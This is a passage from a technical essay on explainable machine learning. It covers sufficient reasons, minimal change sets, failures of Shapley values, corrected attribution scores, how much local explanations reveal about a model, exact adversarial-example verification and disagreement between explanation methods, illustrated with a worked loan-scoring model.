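Income and length together are the only sufficient reason. An anchor with a precision of 100% gives the same kind of guarantee, but it can also use ranges of values.

A minimal change set is a set of features that can change the prediction when altered, again with no unnecessary features. This approval has two, income alone and length alone, because the applicant's ICE curves for both features cross the decision boundary. Contract type is in neither set, nor in the sufficient reason. Logicians call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason, so contract type is irrelevant to this approval.

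Sufficient reasons and minimal change sets determine each other. A sufficient reason must include at least one feature from every minimal change set, or someone could change the prediction without changing any feature in the sufficient reason. Here it must include both income and length. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva proved a more general version in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2019), for conditions that aren't tied to one case. They define an explanation as a minimal set of conditions that guarantees a prediction, and a counterexample as a minimal set that rules it out. Every explanation contradicts every counterexample on at least one feature. Otherwise a single case could satisfy both, and the model would have to give it two different predictions.

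Their example is a textbook model that predicts whether a customer will wait for a table at a restaurant. It has two explanations for "will wait":

- There are some other customers, and the estimated wait is at most 60 minutes.
- It is the weekend, the restaurant isn't in the top price class, and the estimated wait is at most 60 minutes.

And it has three counterexamples:

- The estimated wait is more than 60 minutes.
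- It is a weekday, and the restaurant is either empty or full.
- The restaurant is in the top price class, and it is either empty or full.

We can derive the counterexamples from the explanations by contradicting at least one condition in each. A wait of more than 60 minutes contradicts both explanations. With a shorter wait, only an empty or full restaurant contradicts the first explanation, and contradicting the second then requires either a weekday or top prices. This gives exactly the three counterexamples, and applying the same procedure to them gives back the two explanations.

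Ignatiev and colleagues also tried this on a neural network that distinguishes handwritten 5s from 6s. In one image of a 5, they let 20 pixels vary between black and white and fixed the rest. Any one black pixel among the 20 guaranteed a "5", so the only counterexample made all 20 white, which the network classified as a 6. They restricted the test to a small patch because each step requires solving an NP-hard problem (one for which no fast general method is known), and the number of explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features.

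Changing the features in a minimal change set to suitable new values produces an adversarial example. If distance is the number of features changed, the nearest adversarial example changes the features in the smallest minimal change set. This uses "adversarial example" loosely, because each feature can change by as much as its range allows and the new decision doesn't have to be wrong.

### How the contributions cancel out

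Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give a very small example. A regression tree has two features, each either 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally likely:

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The case to explain is the last row. Its output is 1 because x1 is 1, and x2 makes no difference. x1 is the only sufficient reason and the only minimal change set. The ICE curve for x2 is flat, while the curve for x1 falls from 3/2 to 1.

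The average output is 3/4. Revealing x1 first raises the expected output to 1, so x1 contributes +1/4. Revealing x2 first raises the expected output to 5/4, and revealing x1 then lowers it to 1, so x1 contributes −1/4. Each order has a weight of 1/2, so the Shapley value of x1 is 1/8 − 1/8 = 0. Revealing x2 adds 1/2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1/4. This is the whole difference between the output and the average, even though x1 is the feature that decides the output.

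Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, show how to construct any number of such models. Let the output be a whenever x1 is 1, b at (0, 1) and c at (0, 0). For the case (1, 1), the Shapley values are

φ1 = a/2 − 3b/8 − c/8

φ2 = (b − c)/8

The Shapley value of x1 is 0 whenever a = 3b/4 + c/4. For example, when a = 1, b = 3 and c = −5, the value is 0 for x1 and 1 for x2. Other choices of a, b and c that satisfy the equation can make the value for x2 arbitrarily large.

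An exact 0 requires an exact balance, which will be rare in a trained model, but a value close to 0 is almost as misleading. If the output at (0, 1) were 1.6 instead of 1.5, the Shapley values would be about −0.04 for x1 and 0.26 for x2.

The problem also occurs in models without a tree's abrupt jumps. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe a continuous model whose output changes at a limited rate. In the case they explain, x1 again has a Shapley value of 0, although fixing it is enough to guarantee the output.

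They also work through a classifier with three features. It predicts class 1 whenever x1 is 1, and otherwise class 0, 4 or 7, depending on x2 and x3. For the case (1, 1, 2), which belongs to class 1, the Shapley values are 0 for x1, 0.083 for x2 and −0.5 for x3. Here too, the value for x1 results from cancellation:

| Features known before x1 | Change when x1 is revealed | Weight | Weighted change |
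|---|---|---|---|
| none | −5/12 | 1/3 | −5/36 |
| x2 | −2/3 | 1/6 | −4/36 |
| x3 | +1/2 | 1/6 | +3/36 |
| x2 and x3 | +1/2 | 1/3 | +6/36 |

### Relevance and adversarial examples

Huang and Marques-Silva prove that a feature appears in some minimal adversarial example exactly when it is relevant. An adversarial example is minimal if no smaller selection of its changed features would be enough to change the prediction. The result holds because a sufficient reason includes a feature only if, without it, the reason would share no feature with some minimal change set. A feature that belongs to no such set therefore never appears in a sufficient reason, and the same argument proves the converse.

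The theorem depends on measuring distance by the number of changed features. A loan applicant with an income of 0.5, a contract value of −1 and a very short loan (length −0.8) has a score of 3.4. Even the lowest possible income would leave the score at 0.4, so income is irrelevant to the approval. But with the contract fixed, the nearest boundary point by Euclidean distance has an income 0.52 lower and a length 0.78 higher, so an ordinary adversarial attack can change an irrelevant feature.

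Huang and Marques-Silva then counted how often an irrelevant feature has a larger Shapley value, ignoring the sign, than a relevant one. This happened in 151 of 768 cases for a published decision tree for diagnosing meningitis, and in 82 of 486 for another for judging whether a watermelon is ripe. They also built five decision diagrams from public datasets. Decision diagrams are like decision trees, but their branches can rejoin. For these, the share of affected cases ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%.

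These figures come from exact Shapley values, so sampling error did not affect them. But the calculations treat every combination of feature values as equally likely, whereas among real patients or watermelons some combinations are more common than others. A case also counts as affected if a single irrelevant feature narrowly outranks the least important relevant one. The percentages therefore don't show how often the top of the ranking, the part most users look at, is wrong.

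In one of the meningitis cases, the tree diagnoses the disease in a patient without petechiae, small red spots on the skin. The diagnosis has two sufficient reasons: age with vomiting status, and age with the type of area where the patient lives. Whether the patient has petechiae is irrelevant, but this feature's Shapley value is −0.143, about three times the size of the values for vomiting and area, which are 0.045 each.

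### What a value of zero means

Part of the problem in the three-feature classifier comes from using class labels as numbers. The classes 0, 1, 4 and 7 are only names, but the calculation averages them. Renaming class 4 as 2 and class 7 as 3 doesn't change how the model sorts cases, but the Shapley values become 0.28, 0.03 and −0.22, with x1 now having the largest. If we instead explain whether the model predicts class 1, as a yes-or-no output, the values are 0.5 for x1 and 0 for the other two.

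This objection applies to the classifier but not to the regression tree, whose outputs are real quantities. It also doesn't resolve the problem for yes-or-no models in general. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) checked all 65,534 functions of four yes-or-no variables whose output isn't constant. In 65,320 of them, some irrelevant feature had a Shapley value other than 0. These values weren't always small compared with those of relevant features. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) found that an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 61.75% of the functions. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) treats cases where an irrelevant feature has the largest value of all as a separate problem.

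A more fundamental reply is that Shapley values compare a case with the average and were never meant to identify the features a decision depends on. In the regression tree, the output averages 1.25 for inputs with x2 = 1 and 0.75 overall. The value of 0.25 for x2 reflects this difference, even though x2 can't change the output once x1 is 1. The meningitis patient's −0.143 has a similar explanation. The tree diagnoses the disease in everyone with petechiae, so their absence makes the diagnosis less likely when little else is known, but this patient would get the diagnosis with or without them.

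Huang and Marques-Silva rejected the objection that the two approaches measure different things. They can't see any meaning for a Shapley value that would stop such results from misleading people. They also point out that Štrumbelj and Kononenko promised a contribution of 0 for any feature with no influence on the prediction. The null player property guarantees less than that promise suggests, because it concerns the expected prediction. In the regression tree, x2 changes the expected prediction when it comes first.

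*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) cites an earlier result that a Shapley value measures how sufficient a feature is across different subsets. This might explain why it misses necessary features, but it isn't a full defence, because x1 in the regression tree is sufficient by itself to guarantee the output and still gets 0. A Shapley value depends on how a feature moves the expected output, and a feature can guarantee an output without moving the expectation consistently in one direction.

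The comparison with the average therefore gives these numbers a legitimate meaning, and "refutation" is too strong a word for what the examples establish. They do refute a common reading of Shapley values, which takes a value of 0 as evidence that a feature played no part in the decision and a large value as evidence that changing the feature would alter it.

In a third reply, Amoukou and Brunel accept the examples but attribute the problem to the value function rather than to Shapley's formula. They observe that contributions can cancel because the expected prediction can fall as more features become known. In the regression tree, it falls from 5/4 when only x2 is known to 1 when both features are known. They contrast this with a global measure, the share of the output's variance that a set of features explains. Adding a feature never reduces that share, so no contribution is negative and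 none can cancel.

Létoffé and colleagues share this view and keep the Shapley formula. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which is mainly about finding which database facts are responsible for an answer, also describes the usual average as only one possible choice and suggests that other Shapley-based measures could avoid its drawbacks. Switching to a fixed baseline doesn't seem to help, since it produced even more mismatches in Huang and Marques-Silva's early experiments on yes-or-no classifiers.

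### Scores based on sufficient reasons

The corrected scores that Létoffé and colleagues proposed in 2024 use a value function with only two values:

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise

A feature's score is then the share of all orders in which revealing it completes the guarantee. The Shapley–Shubik index of 1954 uses the same calculation to measure how often a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. In the regression tree, x1 gets 1 and x2 gets 0. In the three-feature classifier, x1 gets 1 and the other two get 0.

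If fixing some features guarantees the prediction, fixing more still guarantees it, so no contribution is negative. Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature's corrected score is 0 exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The scores don't depend on the numbers assigned to the classes, and they work for classes that have only names. Testing whether altering a set of features can change the prediction, instead of whether fixing the set guarantees it, gives the same scores. They therefore also count how often a feature completes the set needed for an adversarial example.

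Létoffé and colleagues also offer a simpler repair, sSHAP. It replaces the model's output with 1 if the prediction matches the one to be explained and 0 if it doesn't, then runs ordinary SHAP. On six small decision trees with a total of 112 cases, SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 cases, while sSHAP never did. sSHAP takes about as long as SHAP but isn't guaranteed to avoid the problem, because it turns every model into a yes-or-no classifier, and the same problem can occur with those.

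All three kinds of score can be worked out by hand for the approved loan applicant:

| | Income | Length | Contract type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of the score | 1.0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Shapley value of the decision, as in sSHAP | 0.383 | 0.142 | −0.025 |
| Corrected score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Explaining the decision instead of the score removes most of the credit for contract type, and the corrected score removes all of it. But the corrected scores don't show that the applicant's income is well above average or that the length of the loan lowered the score. They also don't distinguish a bank that requires both a guarantor and a home from one that accepts either, because an applicant with both gets 0.5 for each feature under both rules.

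The guarantee must also hold for every combination of feature values, including combinations that never occur when features are correlated. Whether a feature counts as relevant can therefore depend on combinations that no real person has.

#### The cost of a guarantee

Checking a guarantee is often harder than calculating an average. For certain logical circuits, computing exact Shapley values takes polynomial time in the circuit's size, but computing the corrected scores is NP-hard. The corrected scores are easy to compute from a table of the outputs for every possible input, but such a table is feasible only for very small models.

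The program nuSHAP approximates the corrected scores by sampling feature orders. For complex models, it checks the guarantee only against a sample of inputs, such as the training data, so "guaranteed" means that the sample contains no exception. Like conditional values estimated from exact matches, this test is unreliable when feature values are nearly unique. For example, income alone passes the test if nobody else in the sample has exactly the applicant's income.

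In tests that Létoffé and colleagues reported in 2026, nuSHAP took 1.5 to 4.5 seconds per case on ten tabular datasets. SHAP was faster on five and slower on the other five, where it took up to 28 seconds. For images of handwritten digits, nuSHAP took 49 seconds and SHAP took 281. These times are for the sample-based version, so they don't show that true guarantees can be checked quickly.

The tests also compared the two programs' five highest-ranked features, using a measure that runs from 0 for no overlap to nearly 1 for identical lists and gives the most weight to the top positions. The average was 0.84 for a dataset of iris flowers but only 0.05 for one tabular dataset and 0 for the digits. Létoffé and colleagues conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the programs' results, which seems too sweeping given the iris data. Low agreement also doesn't measure SHAP's errors,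 since the two programs estimate different quantities.

The corrected scores also do not reflect partial guarantees. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, address this by counting the adversarial examples that fixing a feature rules out. In their example, changing any two of the three features can alter the prediction, so each feature has a corrected score of 1/3. But only one adversarial example changes x1 and x2, while four change x1 and x3 and two change x2 and x3.

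The two features that an adversarial example changes share its weight equally, since fixing either one would rule out the example. The totals are 2.5 for x1, 1.5 for x2 and 3 for x3, up to a constant factor. For decision trees, these scores can be computed in polynomial time.

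## How much one explanation reveals about the model

Suppose a second applicant on a −1 contract has an income of 0.6 and a loan length of 0.1. This person earns more than the applicant whose approval we have been explaining (income 0.5, length 0.2) and wants a shorter loan. Anyone who has seen the explanations of the first approval would expect the second applicant to be approved too. The loan model approves the second applicant, with a score of 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9.

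Now change the model in two places, both on −1 contracts only:

- Applicants with an income between 0.59 and 0.61 and a length between 0.09 and 0.11 get a score of −1.
- Applicants whose income and length are both between −0.6 and −0.4 get 0.019 more than before.

The altered model refuses the second applicant, but all three explanations of the first approval stay the same. The ICE curves don't change because nobody affected has an income of 0.5 or a length of 0.2. The Shapley values also depend on the average score of −1 contracts, which stays the same because 0.01% of these applicants lose 1.9 on average and 1% gain 0.019. The adversarial example doesn't change because the nearest boundary point is still 0.111 away, while the small square of refusals begins at a distance of 0.127.

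The reader therefore can't tell from the explanations which of the two models the bank uses. A reader who expects the second applicant to get a loan is relying on their own assumption that models don't have holes like this one.

### Ruling out behaviour

Günther and colleagues turned this problem into a general test. The reader starts with a class F of models they consider possible, such as all decision trees. The prediction for the case x0 narrows the class, and the explanation may narrow it further:

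F_predict = all models g in F with g(x0) = f(x0)

F_explain = all models in F_predict for which the same explanation of x0 is correct

We then draw a random sample of other cases. The explanation is informative if there is some chance that a model in F_predict gives this sample a set of outputs that no model in F_explain can give it. An uninformative explanation rules out no set of outputs that was possible before it, however large the sample.

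Ruling out some models is too weak a test of an explanation, because an explanation can do that without telling the reader anything about other people. The gradient of a decision tree is 0 almost everywhere, because a tree's output is constant within each leaf. A gradient of 0 therefore rules out only the trees that have a split exactly at x0, and moving such a split slightly gives a tree with the same predictions for everyone in the sample.

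How much an explanation reveals also depends on what the reader already knows. A reader who knows that the model is linear in income and length on −1 contracts can work out the whole model for those contracts from the applicant's score of 0.4 and the slopes 2 and −3: 0.4 + 2·(x1 − 0.5) − 3·(x2 − 0.2) = 2·x1 − 3·x2. A reader who already knew the slopes would learn nothing from the gradient.

The test is easy to pass. An explanation passes if it rules out anything, even in a tiny region, and even if no person could work out what. Failing it is therefore a serious defect, while passing it doesn't make an explanation useful. The main results, for tabular data with continuous features, are these:

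| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | differentiable functions, even with limited slopes | functions whose slopes are limited and change at a limited rate |
| Marginal Shapley values | trees of any depth; sums of one-feature trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision 100% | | trees of any depth |
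| Some input with another decision | trees of any depth; continuous functions | trees of limited depth |
| The nearest input with another decision | | trees of any depth; continuous functions |

### Gradients

A gradient fails when the slope can change abruptly. Take the applicant's score on a −1 contract and add a ripple:

2·x1 − 3·x2 − 0.01·sin(500·(x1 − 0.5))

The ripple never moves the score by more than 0.01, but at an income of 0.5 it changes the slope for income from 2 to −3. Someone who read that gradient would conclude that earning more lowers the score, although any increase in income large enough to matter raises it. The proof for differentiable functions also relies on changing the gradient locally. Given any model and any sample, one can change the model in a neighbourhood of x0 too small to contain anyone in the sample, and give it whatever gradient the proof needs there.

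Limiting the size of the slope doesn't prevent this, because a slope can stay within its limits and still change over an arbitrarily short distance. The reader also needs a limit β on how fast the gradient changes. In that case

| f(y) − f(x0) − ∇f(x0)·(y − x0) | ≤ (β/2)·‖y − x0‖²

so the slopes predict other people's scores with a known maximum error. If the bank guaranteed β = 1, an applicant with the same loan and an income of 0.4 would have a score between 0.195 and 0.205, and the reader could be certain of an approval.

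### Shapley values

The marginal Shapley values for x0 depend only on the model's average output across the population and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with x0. When features are continuous, a randomly drawn person almost never shares a value with x0, so the model's outputs for almost everyone else affect the Shapley values only through that average.

The proof for trees of any depth builds a model much like the one that refuses the second applicant:

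1. Put each person in the sample in a tiny leaf of their own, and give that leaf any output.
2. Leave the model unchanged wherever an input shares a value with x0.
3. Adjust the output in some other region until the average is back where it was.

The Shapley values haven't moved, and the people in the sample can have any predictions at all.

The result for additive trees is more surprising because Shapley values work best on additive models. In these models, a feature's Shapley value is the height of its own component above that component's average. For the loan applicant, an income of 0.5 adds 1 more than income adds on average. This doesn't determine what an income of 0.6 adds, which could be any amount if the component can jump anywhere.

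Limiting the depth helps because a tree with K levels has at most 2^K leaves. Some samples need all of them, so none remain for step 3. The Shapley values add up to the prediction minus the average output, so they reveal that average, and a tree with no spare leaves may be unable to match it. The proof uses only this sum, not how it is divided among the features. A bank that published only its average score would pass the test for the same reason, so this positive result is weak support for the individual Shapley values. The result also weakens quickly with depth, because a tree with 20 levels can have about a million leaves and the proof needs a sample large enough to use them all.

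Correlation between features can make Shapley values uninformative even for simple models. Günther and colleagues consider functions that are constant on each cell of a fixed grid. Shapley values are informative for these functions when the data are spread over the whole grid. If two features are always equal, all the data lie on the grid's diagonal, but the marginal calculation also uses the empty cells off the diagonal. Changing the outputs in those cells can therefore produce any explanation possible in the class without affecting any real prediction. For this case, the proof assumes that the reader already knows the average output.

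The negative results for gradients, Shapley values and arbitrary counterfactuals hold for any finite number of explained cases, so they also apply when people average Shapley values over many cases to understand a model as a whole. Even a thousand explained applicants share no exact values with the next one. Anchors are a partial exception, since two imperfect rules that overlap can together guarantee the decision in the overlap.

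### ICE curves

Günther and colleagues don't analyse ICE curves, but their proof for trees appears to cover them. This is an inference from the proof, not a published theorem. Every point on one of x0's ICE curves keeps all but one of x0's feature values, so in a model with at least two features, it lies in the part of the input space that step 2 leaves unchanged. The altered tree therefore has the same ICE curves as the original for every feature, as well as the same Shapley values. Someone who had all of x0's ICE curves and Shapley values could still be unable to exclude any prediction for a random sample of other people.

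A result in the paper supports this. Some counterfactual methods look for the nearest point where the decision flips by varying one feature at a time, which amounts to finding where the ICE curves cross the threshold. For complex models, this search is uninformative even if it is exact, because a random person has zero probability of lying on the lines it searches.

The inference doesn't extend to additive models. There, the curves together determine the model completely:

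f(x) = Σ ICEj(xj) − (d − 1)·f(x0)

On a −1 contract, the applicant's curves are 2·x1 − 0.6 for income and 1 − 3·x2 for length. Adding them and subtracting 0.4 gives 2·x1 − 3·x2, which is the model. Shapley values are uninformative for additive trees of any depth, so a reader who knows that a model is additive learns far more from a full set of curves. The curves are also more informative when features have only a few possible values. If every feature is a yes-or-no answer, other people may well differ from x0 in just one feature, and the curve for that feature contains their exact predictions.

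### A nearest input is worth more than a near one

A counterfactual or adversarial example shows that one other input gets a different decision. If the model can be arbitrarily complex, this tells us nothing about any third input, because a model class that can fit any finite set of points can fit those two along with either decision for the third. Günther and colleagues illustrate this with a random forest in which a slight move away from the counterfactual switches the decision back.

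No input closer than the nearest adversarial example can have a different decision. For the loan applicant, this guarantees that everyone on a −1 contract within a distance of 0.111 gets a loan, which covers about 1% of the applicants on this contract. The guarantee also holds in the model with the hole. The second applicant is 0.141 away, just outside the circle it covers. Moving the hole inside this circle would have changed the nearest adversarial example and revealed the hole.

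A search that only finds a close input provides no such guarantee. Suppose it lowers the applicant's income to just under 0.3 and stops, at a distance of 0.2. A reader who assumed that the bank approves everyone within 0.2 of the applicant would expect it to approve someone with an income of 0.42 and a loan length of 0.3. This person is 0.128 away, but the bank refuses the loan, with a score of −0.06.

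The usual constraints on counterfactuals also remove the guarantee. Günther and colleagues tried several relaxed definitions of "nearest" and found all of them uninformative for complex models. The same reasoning seems to apply to a search that holds age fixed. Any guarantee it gives covers only people of exactly the same age, and if age is continuous, a random person has probability zero of being that age.

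#### Finding the true minimum

Günther and colleagues write that all practical counterfactual methods rely on heuristic searches, but exact methods exist for small networks. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) uses a program that translates the network into a system of constraints and determines whether any input within a given radius changes the decision. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), the program keeps reducing the radius until it can prove that no such input is left, so the last adversarial example it found is the closest. Carlini and colleagues proved that one defence, adversarial retraining, had made the smallest change that alters the decision 4.2 times as large. They chose proof over further attacks because attackers had already broken more than half of the defences in papers accepted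 at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference.

*Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks* (2025) uses a newer formulation that finds the largest lead a chosen wrong class can have over the original class within the radius. If that lead isn't positive, no input within the radius switches the decision to that class. A full guarantee requires repeating this for every other class.

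*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that exact verification is NP-hard, so programs either approximate or take much longer to give a complete answer. Approximate methods bound the worst case from two sides. An attack finds an input for which the correct class has a small lead, and the smallest lead in the range can be no larger than that. A certified method calculates a lead that no input in the range can fall below. If that figure is positive, the range contains no adversarial example, even though nobody has found the nearest one.

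The answer is unknown between the two figures. For a large image network, *SDP-CROWN* (2025) found that the certified figure from an established method dropped rapidly as the radius grew, far below anything an attack achieved. Its own method narrowed the gap considerably. The attack's figure can also be poor. In the *E-Globe* (2026) tests, a standard gradient attack averaged 0.002 seconds per image, but its estimate of the worst case was often off by more than 0.2. When it found no adversarial example, it provided no valid bound, so a failed attack is weak evidence of safety.

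### Shapley values and yes-or-no questions

People often use an explanation to answer a specific question, such as whether earning more would raise the score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies how well feature scores answer such questions. Its main results cover methods that are complete and linear, properties that correspond to the efficiency and additivity of Shapley values. These methods include marginal Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input to the case.

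They treat the user's conclusion as a hypothesis test. The user looks at the scores and decides, for instance, whether raising a feature raises the output near this case, or whether the output responds to the feature at all. Two figures describe the quality of the test:

- Sensitivity is the lowest probability of a "yes" among all models for which "yes" is correct.
- Specificity is the lowest probability of a "no" among all models for which "no" is correct.

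Someone who ignores the explanation and says "yes" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for moderately rich classes of models, which neural networks easily provide, no test based on these scores does better than that:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

We can see why by replacing the term 2·x1 in the loan model with a function that has a kink. The table gives what income adds to the score under each version, with straight lines between the values shown:

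| Income | −1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original term | −2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Term with a kink | −2 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |

Both terms average 0 over the population and equal 1 at the applicant's income. The prediction is therefore 0.4 in both models, and the Shapley values are 1.0, −0.3 and −0.3. But a slightly higher income raises the score in the original model and lowers it in the other. A test that uses only the Shapley values cannot distinguish the two models. If it returns "yes, the score rises" with probability p, it is right with probability p for the original model and 1 − p for the other.

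This model has just two bends in one term and no strange holes, so the result is harder to dismiss here than in the proof for trees, which uses tiny leaves. The theorem still covers only the worst case, so it doesn't mean that Shapley values do no better than guessing on a typical model. If most models in use respond to income in one direction only, a positive Shapley value for an above-average income is decent evidence that more income helps.

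Bilodeau and colleagues proved that attribution methods that satisfy two popular requirements can fail to answer simple questions about the model. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly summarise the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) offers a separate impossibility result, for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead of individual ones.

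Other methods can answer the question about income. The gradient differs between the two models, although it is reliable only in a very small neighbourhood. The ICE curve also differs, and it shows where the effect reverses. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model repeatedly on inputs chosen to find out. They show that this can outperform more complex attribution methods.

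### How much this matters for real models

Günther and colleagues count only what a reader can exclude with certainty. One could object that banks don't use models with a refusal zone 0.02 wide, and learning algorithms are much more likely to produce some trees than others. A reader who judges some models less likely than others could therefore learn something from an explanation that is uninformative by Günther and colleagues' definition. They leave the study of such readers to future work.

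The strength of this objection depends on the model. It seems right for a regression with a few smooth terms. For image classifiers, adversarial examples show directly that the decision can switch very close to ordinary inputs, so a reader has no good reason to assume that the model behaves smoothly there. Random forests are also known to have ragged boundaries. The objection relies on an assumption about the model rather than a mathematical guarantee, and anyone using it should check that assumption first.

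Some uses don't require a guarantee. Günther and colleagues say their results don't make local explanations wrong or useless, and they still consider these explanations a reasonable heuristic for exploring data and debugging. The developer who noticed a newsgroup classifier relying on the word "Posting" could confirm the suspicion by deleting the word from other messages, but an applicant deciding whether to contest a refusal usually can't run such a check.

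A provider can make the explanation informative for that applicant by adding facts about the model. A gradient becomes informative if the provider also reports a radius and a limit on how much the gradient changes within it, even when the model is arbitrarily complex elsewhere. A counterfactual becomes informative if the provider also reports its score and a limit L on how fast scores can change. In the loan model, L is √13 on a −1 contract. Without L, a counterfactual on this contract with an income of 0.3 and a loan length of 0.3 shows only that the bank refuses that input. Its score is −0.3, so L implies that the bank also refuses everyone on this contract within a distance of 0.3/√13 = 0.083.

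These additions have to be true, and the recipient can't verify them from the explanation. For a large network, a proven limit may also be so loose that the guaranteed region contains almost nobody. The explanation would still count as informative, because the definition requires only some chance that the region contains another person.

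## How often explanations disagree in practice

We can trace every disagreement in the loan example to its cause because we know the formula. For real models, researchers have counted how often explanations disagree across methods, across repeated runs of one method, and across models that make the same decision.

### What practitioners call a disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two almost always applied several explanation methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one said that the sizes of the scores aren't comparable between methods. They instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and with which sign.

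Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four compare only the top k features of each explanation, and the last two in the table compare any chosen set of features. We can try them on the approved loan applicant (income 0.5, length 0.2). If we treat the −1 contract as fixed, the score is 2·x1 − 3·x2. The Shapley values comparing the applicant with other people on this contract are 1.0 for income and −0.6 for length. The gradient is 2 for income and −3 for length.

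| Measure | What it counts | Shapley values against gradient, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | top features that appear in both lists | 1 |
| Sign agreement | those that also have the same sign | 1 |
| Rank agreement | those that also have the same position | 0 |
| Signed rank agreement | those with the same sign and position | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | pairs of features in the same order | 0 |
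| Rank correlation | similarity of the whole order, from −1 to 1 | −1 |

The rank correlation is −1, yet both explanations are correct, because length has the steeper slope and the applicant's income is further from average.

### Six methods on the same model

Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods on records of 4,937 criminal defendants (the COMPAS data, with seven features), 1,000 German credit applications (with 20 features), news articles and photographs. They ran the sampling methods until more samples hardly changed the result, and KernelSHAP covered every combination of features in the COMPAS data, so sampling error explains little of what they found.

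For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants. The methods seemed to agree more on which features belonged in the top five, but the data has only seven features, so two random rankings would share 71% of their top five on average. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German credit data, which has more features and therefore more possible rankings.

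The gradient-based methods formed two groups. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the case. Gradient×Input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. Methods from different groups agreed poorly. The loan applicant example shows why one would expect this. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad give 2 and −3, while Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients give 1.0 and −0.6 if Integrated Gradients starts from the average applicant.

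For the news articles, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. This measure is strict, because one extra word at the top of a list moves every other word out of position. But rank correlations were also modest, ranging from 0.2 to 0.4 between KernelSHAP and the other methods and from 0.4 to 0.6 for LIME.

The strongest and weakest agreement between methods both occurred on photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored the same large regions of each image, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

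*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) compared TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME scores with the rules in the trees of a random forest trained on the German credit data. All three scoring methods associated long loans and large amounts with bad credit risk, and the rules generally supported this. All three also associated the youngest applicants with higher risk, but only TreeSHAP and LIME clearly associated many older applicants with lower risk. For the feature "other instalment plans", the three methods agreed with one another, but the rules indicated the opposite effect.

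Kathirgamanathan and colleagues judged agreement by eye and averaged the scores over ranges of feature values, so conflicts about individual applicants may have cancelled out. A conflict with the rules is also hard to interpret, because the display shows how many rules contain a range of values, and a rule that applies to almost nobody counts as much as one that applies to thousands.

Most studies of disagreement compare feature scores with other feature scores, and few include ICE curves or adversarial examples. In related work already described, Huang and Marques-Silva compared Shapley values with minimal adversarial examples, Herbinger and colleagues compared ICE curves with partial dependence, and Pawelczyk and colleagues compared attacks with counterfactual explanations. None of them measured how often all three methods conflict about the same prediction. Researchers doing so would have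 to choose how to reduce each ICE curve to a number and which distance to use in the adversarial search, and both choices affect the ranking.

### The same method run twice

KernelSHAP can give different explanations of the same prediction when it is run more than once. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* ran it five times on the same trained model and case, each time with a new random sample of 100 reference cases. The table shows the results for one type of neural network.

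| Data | Leading feature changed at least once in five runs | Two runs had different leading features | Two runs had different top threes |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 8.1% | 4.4% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 11.4% | 5.9% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 67.7% | 42.9% | 49% |

The first column counts cases, and the other two count pairs of runs. Give Me Some Credit contains 45,000 borrowers' records, each with ten features. KernelSHAP was allowed enough evaluations to cover every subset of those features, so the changes on this dataset came from the choice of reference cases.

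The scores changed very little between runs. Practically no pair of runs differed more than the study's random baseline in the overall distance between their explanations. The rankings changed because many features had nearly equal scores.

The loan applicant has the same problem. When the applicant is compared with the whole population, length and contract type both have a Shapley value of −0.3. With 100 random reference applicants, the difference between the two features' estimates has a standard deviation of about 0.18, so chance decides which feature ranks second. Income, at 1.0, will almost always rank first. A user who sees only the ranking can't tell that the first place is reliable but the second is due to chance.

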